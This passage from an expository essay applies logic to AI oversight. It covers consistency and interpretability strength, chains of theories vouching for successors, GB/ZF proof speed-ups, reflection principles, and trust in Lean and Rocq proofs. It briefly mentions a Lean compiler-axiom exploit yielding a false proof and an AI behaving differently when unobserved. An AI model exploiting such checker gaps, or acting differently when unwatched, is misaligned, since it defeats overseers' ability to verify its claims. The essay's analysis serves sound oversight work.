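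So if this procedure works for two theories, one of them proves every arithmetical theorem of the other. The set theorist John Steel has stressed this agreement, which extends to many claims about real numbers. It would be very useful to an overseer, because two systems that disagreed about infinite sets could still never contradict each other about whether a program halts.

Meadows acknowledges that the evidence has gaps. For example, set theorists expect the widely studied proper forcing axiom to match the existence of a supercompact cardinal, but they had not proved this when Meadows wrote.

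### Hamkins's counterexamples

Hamkins tries to find incomparable statements that don't look like logicians' tricks, including some about tilings. Given any program, one can design a finite set of polygonal tiles that covers the plane exactly when the program never halts. Hamkins proves that there are two sets of tiles for which the claims "these tiles can cover the plane" have incomparable consistency strengths over PA. PA with either claim also cannot interpret PA with the other. Each claim is Π1, because tiles can cover the plane exactly when they can cover every finite region. If PA with one claim interpreted PA with the other, it would therefore prove the other claim, and the consistency strengths would be comparable.

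Other examples involve large cardinals. One can assert that there are as many measurable cardinals as there are steps in a particular program's run, instead of naming a number such as ten. For suitable programs, two such assertions are incomparable because set theory can't prove which program runs longer.

A third group concerns how the axioms of a theory are listed. Hamkins's "cautious enumeration" of ZFC lists the usual axioms one by one, but stops if the axioms listed so far yield a proof that ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC doesn't prove its own inconsistency, the enumeration never stops, and it lists every axiom of ZFC. But ZFC can't prove that the list is complete, and the cautious version has strictly lower consistency strength. A doubly cautious version also stops at a proof that such a proof exists and is weaker still, and the sequence of ever weaker versions continues forever.

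These enumerations all produce the same axioms, so the theories trivially interpret one another and are counterexamples only for consistency strength. Adding each enumeration's consistency sentence to PA gives counterexamples for interpretability. By the Π1 test, PA plus the cautious version's consistency sentence doesn't interpret PA + Con(ZFC), and the same holds at each further step down.

Hamkins argues that the cautious enumeration is natural because it is what mathematicians would do. If someone found a proof in ZFC that ZFC is inconsistent, mathematicians would stop and reconsider. Meadows reports Steel's reply that they would conclude the ideas behind the axioms were wrong and retreat based on an analysis of the mistake, rather than simply keep whatever axioms they had listed so far.

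Meadows also replies to the examples that use programs to count cardinals. In the real world both programs run forever, and both assertions amount to saying that there are infinitely many of the cardinals. The assertions differ in strength only because some models of set theory contain extra "numbers", like those in Feferman's translation, at which the programs appear to stop.

### The trouble with "natural"

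Neither side can prove its case, because nobody has defined what makes a theory natural. Steel calls a theory natural if set theorists have considered it because of some set-theoretic idea behind it. By this standard, a theory built as a counterexample is suspect because of its origin. Meadows admits that this favours defenders of the well-ordering, who only have to cast doubt on whether a proposed counterexample is natural. Walsh allows that the pattern might be an illusion due to too few examples. Hamkins would drop the word "natural" and ask people to specify the mathematical features they want in a theory.

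Pakhomov and Lazar do something close to this. They define a family of theories between ACA₀ and a much stronger theory called Bar Induction, which allows induction along any well-ordering. The family contains every theory that can be built from ACA₀ with a fixed list of operations, such as adding the claim that all sentences of a certain class provable in a given theory are true. Several standard theories belong to the family. Pakhomov and Lazar prove that consistency strength well-orders the family, apart from ties. Their theorem does not require a definition of "natural", but it leaves open how many of the natural theories in this range belong to the family.

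Hamkins's tilings seem to mean that a natural subject matter doesn't guarantee comparability. If defenders of the well-ordering are right, comparability depends on why people adopted the axioms. That gives an overseer some reason to expect comparability when mathematicians chose the system's axioms, as they did for Lean. The evidence doesn't support the same expectation for a system that found its own axioms by some other process.

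### Chains of reasoners that vouch for one another

Suppose each reasoner is a theory extending PA, and T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent, T₁ proves that T₂ is consistent, and so on. Each theory is then strictly weaker in interpretability strength than the one before it. T₀ interprets T₁ by the completeness construction, but T₁ can't interpret T₀, because T₀ contains arithmetic and proves Con(T₁). In oversight by stages, each trusted system vets a somewhat stronger one, so it can't justify that step by proving the stronger system consistent, and the overseer needs some other reason for trust.

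Such a chain can't return to its starting point. Łełyk and Walsh (2025) explain in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* that the first theory in a circle could combine all the consistency proofs into a proof of its own consistency. Gödel's theorem rules that out for consistent theories. But the chain can be endless. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Solovay found that a computer can list an endless chain of sound theories, each of which proves the next consistent. No such chain of consistent theories can exist if PA also proves, in a single theorem, that every theory in the chain proves the next one consistent.

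Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, gives an explicit chain that came out of work with Paul Christiano. The theory Tₙ consists of PA and one further axiom:

**If n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.**

For any particular n, PA can prove by calculation that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, so Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁). But PA can't prove that no n encodes one, because that would amount to proving that ZFC is consistent.

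If ZFC is consistent, then so are all of these theories. To show this, first suppose that ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that encodes a contradiction in it. The extra axiom of Tₙ then has a false condition, so Tₙ proves only what PA proves. Tₙ₋₁ amounts to PA + Con(PA), the theory before it adds one more consistency statement, and so on back to T₀. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent, so it proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent. Equivalently, it proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent. Now suppose that T₀ were inconsistent. ZFC could prove this by a finite calculation and would then prove its own consistency, which is impossible if ZFC is consistent. So T₀ is consistent, and therefore so is every later theory, since a theory that proved the consistency of an inconsistent one would itself be inconsistent.

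Löb's theorem explains why PA can't prove that the whole chain descends. Suppose it could, and let D be the claim that every theory in the chain is inconsistent. The following argument then works within PA. If PA proves D, then each Tₙ proves D as well, and so proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent. But Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so Tₙ is inconsistent. Since n was arbitrary, D is true. PA therefore proves "if PA proves D, then D", and by Löb's theorem PA proves D. T₀ then proves that T₁ is both consistent and inconsistent, so T₀ is inconsistent.

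In a chain of overseers, then, every link can be sound and every overseer can have a proof about the next, even though PA has no general proof that the links will continue to hold. Fallenstein had in mind AI agents that build successors, where Löb's theorem causes further difficulties. The agents in this chain lose little by delegating. Logicians often measure a theory's strength by an ordinal, a kind of number that extends counting into the infinite. No sequence of ordinals decreases forever, so all the theories in Fallenstein's chain have the same ordinal from some point on.

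The situation changes if each overseer must prove more than consistency. A theory is 2-consistent if adding any true Π2 sentence to it produces no contradiction. Pakhomov and Walsh proved, as Łełyk and Walsh recall, that no computer can list an endless chain of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next 2-consistent. This holds whether or not PA can prove that the chain descends. The corresponding chains do exist for 1-consistency, which is defined with true Π1 sentences instead.

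For a still stronger kind of trust, no endless chain exists, even one that a computer cannot list. A Π¹₁ claim begins "for every set of numbers" and then refers only to numbers and that set. A theory is reliable, in the sense used here, if every Π¹₁ claim it proves is true. In *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) show that there is no endless sequence of reliable extensions of ACA₀ in which each proves that the next is reliable.

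The short proof in *Reflection ranks via infinitary derivations* (2021) again uses Gödel's second theorem. It works in ACA₀ + E, where E is the claim that such a sequence exists. The first theory, T₀, is reliable, so it is consistent with every true claim of the form "some set of numbers has this property", where the property refers only to numbers and that set. One such claim is that there is a sequence beginning with T₁ in which each theory proves the next reliable. T₀ also proves that T₁ is reliable, so T₀ together with that claim implies E. Since this combination is consistent, ACA₀ + E is consistent too. ACA₀ + E has therefore proved its own consistency, so it must be inconsistent.

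Each reliable theory of this kind therefore has a rank, an ordinal that is higher than the rank of any theory it proves reliable. A chain of overseers that relies on such proofs must end, although its length may depend on which successor the first overseer chooses. An overseer at the first infinite rank can hand over to a reasoner of rank ten or rank one million, and the chain can then continue for at most that many more steps.

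## Agreeing with every conclusion without being able to follow the reasoning

When PA fails to interpret PA + Con(PA), it also lacks one of that theory's conclusions, namely Con(PA). GB and ZF show that simulation can fail even when the overseer lacks no conclusion that it can state. Work by Ilse Novak and Andrzej Mostowski around 1950 established that GB proves nothing new about sets:

**If φ is a sentence about sets only, and GB proves φ, then ZF proves φ.**

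GB is conservative over ZF, meaning that the only theorems it adds are ones ZF's language cannot express, because they all mention classes.

### Why GB proves nothing new about sets

In *The Mostowski Bridge*, Enayat (2025) recalls the proof that GB is conservative over ZF. Suppose ZF does not prove φ. Then ZF has a model in which φ is false. We can keep the model's sets unchanged and add as classes all the collections of sets that are definable in it by a formula of set theory. The enlarged model satisfies the axioms of GB, including predicative comprehension. Since φ mentions only sets, it is still false in the enlarged model, so GB does not prove φ either.

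Taking φ to be a contradiction about sets shows that GB is consistent if ZF is. The converse is immediate because GB includes the axioms of ZF, so the two theories are equiconsistent.

The construction does not give a translation. Replacing classes with the formulas that define them would turn "x belongs to the class" into "x satisfies the formula". ZF would then need a single formula that defines truth for set-theoretic formulas of every complexity, and Tarski proved that a consistent theory of this kind has none.

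### Why ZF cannot interpret GB

Tarski's theorem rules out only this one translation, but an argument from Gödel's second theorem rules out every translation of GB into ZF. Suppose ZF interprets GB. By the converse of Orey's theorem, ZF then proves the consistency of every finite part of GB. GB has finitely many axioms, so ZF proves Con(GB). Since GB includes ZF, ZF also proves Con(ZF), and by Gödel's theorem ZF is inconsistent.

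The argument depends on GB proving everything ZF proves from a finite list of axioms. ZF needs a separate replacement axiom for every formula that defines a function on sets. GB has a single replacement axiom that covers every function that is a class, and a few operations for building classes produce all the functions that ZF's formulas define.

Another such pair is PA and ACA₀, which replaces PA's infinitely many induction axioms with one axiom about all its sets of numbers. ACA₀ too is finitely axiomatizable and conservative over PA, so PA cannot interpret it.

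### Short proofs in GB, long proofs in ZF

Every GB theorem about sets has a ZF proof, but that proof may be much longer. The length of a proof here is the number of symbols in it. Daoud and Pakhomov (2026), in *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields*, define speed-up as follows, where f is a function such as 2ˣ:

**T has an f-speed-up over U if there is a sequence of sentences, provable in both theories, whose shortest T-proofs grow without limit, and from some point on, whenever the shortest T-proof has m symbols, every U-proof has at least f(m).**

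A proof in one of the usual proof systems can be translated into any of the others with only polynomial growth in length, so the choice of system makes little difference to the large speed-ups below.

Write 2ₙ for a tower of n twos. Then 2₁ = 2, 2₂ = 4, 2₃ = 16, 2₄ = 65,536, and 2₅ = 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits. Let Con_ZF(N) be the sentence that no ZF proof with N symbols or fewer ends in a contradiction. Pudlák (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, presents the main result, which he first proved in 1986 and which uses a lemma of Solovay's:

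**There are constants C and ε > 0 such that GB proves Con_ZF(2ₙ) in at most Cn² symbols, while every ZF proof of it has at least (2ₙ)^ε symbols.**

The theorem does not give the constants, so suppose for illustration that C is 1,000 and ε is 1/100. For n = 5, GB then needs at most 25,000 symbols, about ten pages. ZF needs at least 2^655, or about 10^197, which is far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. For n = 6, GB needs at most 36,000 symbols, while the number of symbols ZF needs has more than 10^19,000 digits.

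A GB proof of m symbols can require a ZF proof whose length is a tower of twos with height proportional to √m. Solovay proved in 1990 that the ZF proof never needs to be longer than this, apart from the constant of proportionality. No tower of fixed height, such as 2^(2^m), is enough for every m.

### How GB reaches such large numbers

Mostowski discovered that GB can define truth for sentences about sets. A number k is called good if some class correctly records which set-theoretic sentences built up in at most k steps are true. GB proves that 0 is good, and that if k is good then so is k + 1, because it can define the next record from the previous one. If k is good, no ZF proof with k symbols or fewer ends in a contradiction, since GB can use the record to show that every line of such a proof is true.

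If GB could prove that every number is good, it would prove Con(ZF), and so would ZF, because GB is conservative over ZF. But the definition of "k is good" begins with "there is some class", and GB lacks induction for such properties. Joosten and Visser suggest thinking of such a stretch of numbers as the "small" ones. For each particular number, GB can prove that it is small, but GB can't prove that all numbers are.

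Proving that 2₅ is good one step at a time would take 2₅ steps. Solovay found a shortcut. Call x very good if adding 2ˣ to any good number gives another good number.

- 0 is very good, because adding 2⁰ means adding 1.
- If x is very good, so is x + 1, because adding 2ˣ⁺¹ is the same as adding 2ˣ twice.
- If x is very good, then 2ˣ is good, because 0 is good and 0 + 2ˣ = 2ˣ.

One can then define a third level from the second in the same way, and so on. After n such definitions, GB only has to prove that 1 belongs to the top level. It follows that 2 belongs to the level below, 4 to the next, 16 to the one after that, and finally that 2ₙ is good. Each definition mentions the previous one twice, so writing them out in full would double the length with each level. An equivalent wording that mentions the previous definition only once keeps the proof short.

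### Why ZF has no shortcut

The lower bound for ZF comes from a finite version of Gödel's second theorem, due to Friedman and Pudlák. Self-reference lets us construct a sentence δ that amounts to "no ZF proof of δ has N symbols or fewer". If δ had such a proof, ZF could verify the proof and so refute δ. ZF would then prove a contradiction in at most Nᵏ symbols, for some fixed k. So if ZF is consistent, δ has no proof that short and is therefore true.

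ZF has a short proof that Con_ZF(Nᵏ) implies δ. A proof of Con_ZF(Nᵏ) much shorter than N symbols would therefore give a proof of δ with fewer than N symbols, and no such proof exists. So ZF needs roughly N symbols to rule out contradictions of up to Nᵏ symbols. For a slightly extended proof system, Pudlák improved the bound to about N/(log N)² symbols for Con_ZF(N), which suggests an exponent of 1/100 is very cautious.

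### The same effect in arithmetic

A discussion on a logic mailing list produced a simpler example for ACA₀ and PA. Friedman (2002), in *ACA, Conservativeness, Speed-up, etc*, considered the consistency statement Con(IΣₙ), where IΣₙ is PA with induction only up to complexity n. Any proof of it in PA takes at least n bits. By Gödel's theorem, IΣₙ cannot prove its own consistency, so the proof must use an induction axiom too complex for IΣₙ, and writing that axiom takes about n symbols.

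Friedman suggested that ACA₀ could prove the sentence for 2ₙ in a small constant times n bits. Solovay (2002) replied that the shortest proof instead has length between cn² and Cn², for constants he described as neither very small nor very large. Friedman suspected that a practical difference might already appear at IΣₙ for n = 1,000,000. PA would need at least a million bits, while ACA₀ could use its proof for 2₅, which takes roughly 25C bits.

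Friedman also gave combinatorial examples, which do not mention consistency. Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington found a statement about colouring finite sets of numbers that PA can prove for sets of any fixed size k, but not for all k at once. Any PA proof of the case k is at least k bits long, while ACA₀ has short proofs even when k is a tower of exponentials.

### When proofs do translate cheaply

Proofs in a conservative extension can sometimes be translated efficiently into the base theory. Suppose we add to PA a predicate "true" with the usual rules, for example that "A and B" is true exactly when A is true and B is true, but no induction for properties that mention truth. *Truth and Feasible Reducibility* (Enayat, Łełyk and Wcisło, 2019) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that turns any proof of an arithmetical sentence in this theory into a PA proof of the same sentence. PA also interprets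 the theory.

The theory remains conservative over PA if we add one more axiom, which states that all of PA's induction axioms are true. But PA no longer interprets the theory, and some of the theory's proofs grow by a tower of exponentials when converted to PA. The new axiom lets the theory treat formulas as sets of numbers, so it can interpret ACA₀. *Lévy-Montague reflection is Π^1_1-conservative over WKL_0* (2026) describes polynomial growth and tower growth in proof length as the usual outcomes for conservative extensions.

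The following table separates agreement on conclusions from the cost of translating proofs.

| Overseen system | Overseer | Does the overseer prove every conclusion that it can state? | Can it translate proofs at manageable length? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA with the basic rules for truth | PA | Yes | Yes |
| GB | ZF | Yes | No, some grow by a tower |
| ACA₀ | PA | Yes | No, some grow by a tower |
| ZFC with the continuum hypothesis | ZF | No, it cannot prove the continuum hypothesis | Yes, using the constructible sets |
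| PA + Con(PA) | PA | No, it cannot prove Con(PA) | No translation exists |

The efficient translation of proofs described earlier needs a quick way to prove each translated axiom. Without one, even the translation that changes nothing can make proofs much longer. Enayat and colleagues mention the theory formed by adding the sentences Con_PA(2₁), Con_PA(2₂), and so on to PA as axioms. PA proves all of them, so the two theories have the same theorems, but a sentence with a one-line proof in the larger theory can require an enormous proof in PA.

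Daoud and Pakhomov give an example with two axiom systems for the addition of whole numbers. One has full induction, and the other has a separate axiom for each prime p, listing the p possible remainders on division by p. Both prove the same sentences, including that every number can be divided with remainder by every positive number up to 2^1,024. The system with induction has a short proof of this, but any proof in the other must use the axiom for some prime above 2^512, which alone takes more than 10^154 symbols to write down.

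### An overseer with limited time

Because GB is conservative over ZF, each of its conclusions about sets has a ZF proof, but this doesn't guarantee that an overseer working in ZF could read one. The overseer may often be able to. If a GB proof uses only a few particular classes, such as the class of all one-element sets, the overseer can replace each class with the formula that defines it. This takes more work when the proof uses lemmas about every class, because the overseer must prove each lemma again for every formula the proof applies it to, and these lemmas can depend on one another.

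It is unclear how often this would matter in practice. Pudlák notes that the known lower bounds for strong theories concern artificial statements, and he thinks we are very far from proving that a famous open problem has no short ZF proof. So the theorem is no reason to think that typical GB proofs are hard to convert. But an overseer that relies on conservativity alone has no guarantee that any given GB proof will be easy to convert.

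The overseer can instead give a very short proof in ZF that a ZF proof of Con_ZF(2ₙ) exists. Pudlák's argument is that if ZF is inconsistent, it proves everything, and if ZF is consistent, it can prove Con_ZF(2ₙ) by checking every possible proof with up to 2ₙ symbols. Writing this argument out takes a number of symbols proportional to log n.

To accept Con_ZF(2ₙ) itself, the overseer must still get from "ZF proves it" to "it is true". This step has no short proof in ZF, because such a proof would complete a short ZF proof of Con_ZF(2ₙ), and none exists. But if the overseer adopts Con(ZF) as a new axiom, the conclusion follows almost at once, because if no ZF proof of any length ends in a contradiction, then none with up to 2ₙ symbols does. Assuming that the overseer's own axioms are consistent thus replaces a proof too long to write down, and the overseer never has to reason about classes.

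## What an overseer must assume to accept a given kind of claim

Adopting Con(ZF) as an axiom shortens proofs and also lets an overseer in PA accept some conclusions that PA can't prove, without translating the reasoning behind them. How much the overseer must assume about a system depends on the logical form of the system's claim. Below, the overseer reasons in PA and the system reasons in a theory S that includes Q, either directly or, like ZF, through a standard definition of the numbers.

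### Claims that come with an example

Suppose a system reports that a controller, the program that runs some machine, can enter a forbidden state. This is a Σ1 claim because it is true exactly when some finite sequence of inputs leads to that state. If the system supplies the sequence, the overseer can run the controller on it and check whether it reaches the state. This check works however the system found the sequence, even if S is inconsistent.

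If the system supplies only a proof in S that such a sequence exists, the overseer can search for one, but the search might never end. For example, PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent, yet it proves that a certain program halts even though that program runs forever. So to accept a Σ1 claim without an example, the overseer must assume that S is sound for Σ1 claims. The search is then certain to succeed, although it may take longer than anyone can wait.

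### Claims about every case

Now suppose S proves a Π1 claim π, "every number passes the check". If S is consistent, π is true:

1. Suppose π is false, so that some number n fails the check.
2. The check on n is a finite calculation, so Q proves that n fails.
3. S includes Q, so S also proves that n fails. But S proves that every number passes, so S is inconsistent.

PA can carry out this argument itself. The only general fact it needs is that every true Σ1 sentence has a proof, and Berarducci notes that PA can prove this. The overseer therefore has the theorem

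**PA ⊢ Con(S) → (Prov_S(⌜π⌝) → π).**

An overseer that wants to accept every Π1 theorem of S must assume at least Con(S). The sentence 0 = 1 is Π1, so if all of S's Π1 theorems are true, S doesn't prove 0 = 1. To accept a single claim, the overseer needs to assume only that Q plus the finitely many axioms the proof uses is consistent.

A translation would make this assumption unnecessary, because an overseer in PA that can interpret S can prove π outright.

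Overseers much weaker than PA may have to assume consistency even where it looks trivial. Visser discusses a 1976 theorem by Amala Bezboruah and John Shepherdson about an arithmetic without induction. Under a standard way of coding proofs as numbers, this arithmetic can't prove the consistency of a toy system with only two sentences, one axiom and one rule.

### Claims that something always happens eventually

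"Whenever someone presses the stop button, the controller eventually halts" is a Π2 claim. For every sequence of inputs that includes the button press, there is a number of steps after which the controller has halted. Consistency is not enough here, since PA + ¬Con(PA) proves a false Π2 claim. Soundness for Σ1 claims is enough:

1. Suppose S proves that every number has a partner that passes the check with it, and take any number n.
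2. S then proves that n has a partner, which is a Σ1 claim.
3. S is sound for Σ1 claims, so n really does have a partner. Since n could be any number, the Π2 claim is true.

Assuming that S is sound for Σ1 claims is riskier than assuming that S is consistent, because soundness is harder to test. Consistency, Con(S), is a Π1 claim, so one contradiction would refute it. Soundness for Σ1 claims is a Π2 claim, because it requires that for every proof in S that some number passes a check, there is a number that passes. If S wrongly proves that a program halts, watching the program run will never reveal the mistake.

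### Reflection principles

An assumption of this kind is called a reflection principle. For a given class of sentences, it states:

**Every sentence in the class that S proves is true.**

For Π1 claims, the reflection principle is equivalent to Con(S). For Σ1 claims, it is equivalent to the principle for Π2 claims, by the argument just given. The pattern continues upwards. A Σ2 claim has the form "for some number x, every number y passes the check with x", and a Π3 claim puts "for every number" in front of that. An example of a Π3 claim is "However small the tolerance, the controller eventually stays within it". If S proves this claim and is sound for Σ2 claims, the claim is true by the same three steps.

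Each of these principles is stronger than the one before. For example, let R be the true statement that PA is sound for Σ1 claims. The theory PA + ¬R proves ¬R, which is a false Σ2 claim, but it proves no false Σ1 claim. Suppose it proved a false Σ1 claim σ. Then PA + ¬σ would prove R. But R and ¬σ together imply that PA doesn't prove σ, and hence that PA + ¬σ is consistent. So PA + ¬σ would prove its own consistency and so, by Gödel's theorem, be inconsistent. But PA + ¬σ is consistent, because all its axioms are true.

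No formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical sentences, so no single sentence of arithmetic covers every class. An overseer that wants to accept everything S proves about numbers must add infinitely many axioms, one for each level.

For some systems, the overseer can prove all of this without extra assumptions. Berarducci shows that for each finite part of PA and each n, PA proves that the finite part is sound for Σn claims. An overseer in PA can therefore accept arithmetical claims of any complexity from a system that uses only a fixed finite list of PA's axioms. It can't prove the same about all of PA's axioms together, since even the weakest of these soundness principles implies Con(PA).

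| Kind of claim | Example | What the overseer must assume about S | What a translation of S into PA would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σ1, with the example supplied | These inputs lead to a forbidden state | Nothing | Nothing |
| Σ1, without an example | Some inputs lead to a forbidden state | Soundness for Σ1 claims | Nothing, in general |
| Π1 | No inputs lead to a forbidden state | Consistency | The overseer can prove the claim itself |
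| Π2 | The stop button always halts the controller eventually | Soundness for Σ1 claims | Nothing, in general |
| Π3 | However small the tolerance, the controller eventually stays within it | Soundness for Σ2 claims | Nothing, in general |

Some translations leave the whole numbers unchanged. Gödel's constructible sets, for example, include all the ordinary whole numbers, so an overseer in ZF can prove every arithmetical conclusion of a system that assumes the continuum hypothesis. But with Feferman's translation, the overseer can prove only the Π1 claims.

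### A controller that never enters a forbidden state

Suppose an overseer in PA receives a proof in ZF that the controller never enters a forbidden state. We can number all finite sequences of inputs. The check for the number k is to run the controller on sequence k and see whether a forbidden state occurs, so this is a Π1 claim. PA can't interpret ZF, because ZF proves Con(PA), so the overseer can't rebuild the system's reasoning in general. It can do the following instead:

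1. It runs a proof checker on the file. If the checker accepts, "ZF proves the claim" is a true Σ1 sentence, and PA can prove it.
2. PA proves that if some inputs led to a forbidden state, ZF would prove that they do, and so ZF would be inconsistent.
3. PA therefore proves "if ZF is consistent, the controller never enters a forbidden state".

To accept the conclusion unconditionally, the overseer has to assume that ZF is consistent, written Con(ZF). It doesn't have to believe that infinite sets exist or that the axioms of ZF are true.

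The overseer can also use the conditional to interpret a failure. If the controller described in the proof entered a forbidden state, the record of its inputs and the system's proof would together give a contradiction in ZF. Mathematicians have used ZF for about a century without finding one, so an engineer who saw the real machine fail would first suspect that the installed program differs from the one in the proof, or that the hardware is faulty.

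To accept the claim about the stop button, the overseer must assume that ZF is sound for Σ1 claims, which is a stronger assumption than consistency. But the overseer can instead ask the system to prove something more specific, such as that the controller halts within 1,000 steps of the button press. This is a Π1 claim, since a finite run can refute it, so the overseer needs to assume only that ZF is consistent. Similarly, "from some step onwards, the controller stays within its limits" is a Σ2 claim, but it becomes Π1 if the system names the step.

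A suitable bound isn't always available. ZF proves that certain programs halt on every input, but their running times eventually outgrow every function that PA can prove is defined everywhere. A bound for such a program would be no clearer to the overseer than the original claim. This hardly matters for a stop button, which should work much faster than that.

### What a proof checker leaves to trust

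Proof assistants such as Lean put step 1 into practice. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Claude worked on it for 11 days, largely on its own, and wrote 13 million lines of Lean with 29,500 intermediate theorems. Lean's kernel only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones, without repeating any of Claude's search. Lecture notes from MIT compare a Lean proof to a cryptographic certificate for this reason. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that the kernel will reject an invalid proof, so the software that helps to find the proof does not need to be reliable.

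The overseer still has to trust the kernel, the logic and the formal statement.

According to *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), nobody had reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel. Lean 4 added features to make the kernel faster, including arithmetic on very large numbers, and some soundness bugs appeared. Carneiro responded by writing a second checker in Lean itself. It is 20 to 50% slower than the original and can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. A false proof would now have to pass both checkers, which were written separately.

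Carneiro also began to prove that the new checker is correct. This work revealed an error in his earlier proof that every expression in Lean has essentially one type. The error didn't affect the argument that Lean is consistent, but the checker's correctness depends on some form of that result. The verification was far from finished in 2024, but the two verified checkers that accepted Alpöge's file in 2026 show that it is possible to prove a checker correct.

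Even with a correct kernel, an overseer needs to check which axioms a proof uses. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a bug in a Lean function for extracting part of a text. When the starting position was astronomically high, the function's logical definition correctly gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean has a command that accepts the output of compiled code as proof of a claim, so one could prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one and derive Fermat's Last Theorem from that contradiction in a few lines.

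Lean displayed its usual check marks next to this proof, but the theorem's list of axioms, which Lean prints on request, contained an extra axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler. The kernel accepts any declared axiom without proof, so an overseer has to read this list as well as run the checker.

Carneiro proved that Lean's logic is consistent if ZFC remains consistent when we add, for each n, the axiom that there are n inaccessible cardinals. Any one proof uses only finitely many of Lean's universes, so some particular n is enough for that proof. Carneiro cautions that the result does not apply directly to Lean 4, which changed the theory as well as the program, though later work covers some of the changes.

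Robin's inequality is a Π1 claim, so the arithmetical overseer in the opening case needs to assume only that Lean's axioms are consistent to accept the Riemann hypothesis. It can believe that inaccessible cardinals don't exist, as long as assuming them leads to no contradiction. To accept a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture, which is Π2, the overseer would have to assume that Lean's axioms are sound for Σ1 claims.

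**The formal statement.** The checker confirms that the proof establishes the statement in the file, but people have to judge whether that statement is what they wanted to know. Two cases from October 2026 show how much this judgment can matter.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of clauses, each involving three of the variables. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that for some c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. OpenAI's AI refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than cn for every c > 0. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported that the paper came with a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound. Fortnow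 hadn't verified the argument, but considered it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false.

On its own, the statement that the hypothesis is false is a Π3 claim: for every c there is an algorithm that, for every list of clauses, gives the right answer in fewer than 2^(cn) steps. An overseer that had only a proof of this would need to assume soundness for Σ2 claims. But OpenAI's paper gives the algorithm. With the constants in its time bound written out, the claim is that this algorithm answers every instance correctly within a stated number of steps. One can check any single instance by trying every assignment and counting the algorithm's steps, so the claim is Π1 and the overseer needs to assume only consistency.

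The day after the announcement, Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, examined the formal statement without judging the proof. He found that it correctly expresses the intended result, for a weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. He also calculated from the paper's parameters that the version of the algorithm that achieves the main bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could ever store an input large enough for the algorithm to help. An overseer worried that someone could now solve practical 3-SAT problems faster would learn nothing from the theorem, even though it is true and correctly stated.

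### Proofs about software

In the other case, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The formal statements came from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many inputs to try to make it crash. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines for Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean.

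EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for 239 entry points, the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. In principle, an overseer could confirm this without trusting Claude or Rocq's logic by running each program on every such input. But there are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so in practice it has to rely on the proof. If one of them caused a crash, the record of that run would contradict the proof, so the consistency of Rocq's logic is again enough to rule out crashes.

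The proofs cover only a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, and only the parts of each library that the tests exercise. A flaw in the model, or in a function that no test calls, could leave a real program vulnerable. The Ethereum Foundation listed similar assumptions when it reviewed a Lean verification of SP1, a system for proving cryptographically that a program ran correctly. For example, the verification assumed that the official RISC-V specification had been translated accurately, that memory was consistent, and that certain lookup tables were correct.

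As proofs become easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in choosing what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make this argument about AI-written proofs in general in *The proof is in the spec*. They have an interest in making it because they work for a company that sells verification, but the two cases above support the argument. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, adds that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things, and that systems with this label still have bugs.

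### Questions without a formal statement

Most questions people ask about the safety of an AI system are about whether it is honest, whether a plan would hurt anyone, or whether the system would behave differently if it thought nobody was watching. No one knows how to write these questions as sentences of arithmetic, so an overseer can't decide which reflection principle they require.

One reply is that people can formalize more than they have so far. The work can be surprising even where everyone agrees on what a claim means. *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow's post on the blog Computational Complexity, discusses a short proof about randomized algorithms. With Claude's help, the clever part was not too hard to formalize. The difficulty was a fact so obvious that his own write-up had left it out: a computer can quickly combine a few simple operations. But before he published the post,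 OpenAI released a Lean proof of a much harder result in the same area, and he added that readers could perhaps ignore what he had written. This kind of work is becoming less of an obstacle.

That reply doesn't answer the question about honesty, because people disagree about what honesty means. A formal substitute, such as "the model's answer matches its internal record", might be provable and still leave out most of what people care about. The overseer then has to judge how well the substitute captures honesty, which a proof checker can't do. If the system also wrote the substitute, the overseer has more reason to be careful.

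The objection is right about the limits of proof checking. Machine-checked proofs are most useful for well-defined claims within a larger safety case, such as that a monitor can't crash or that a program can't read a protected file. The rest of the case needs other evidence.

### Checking without understanding

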